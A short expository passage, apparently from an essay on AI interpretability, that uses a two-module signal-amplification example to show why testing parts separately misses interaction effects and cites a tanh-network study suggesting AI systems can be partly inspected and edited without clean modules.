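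To predict how the whole system will behave, a person also has to know how the parts affect one another. Suppose two modules pass a signal back and forth, with one multiplying it by 1.2 and the other by 0.8. Each round trip multiplies the signal by 0.96, so after 100 round trips less than 2 per cent of it remains. If an engineer replaces the second module with one that multiplies by 0.9, each round trip multiplies the signal by 1.08, and after 100 of them it is about 2,200 times as strong. Both versions of the second module are trivial to understand, but an engineer who tested each one separately would not discover that only the first is safe to connect.

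People can also work with some systems that lack modules. In Saha and colleagues' tanh network, no grouping of units separated the two tasks, but removing certain directions of activity damaged one task much more than the other. People might therefore be able to partly inspect and edit an AI system even if the argument from a modular world fails.
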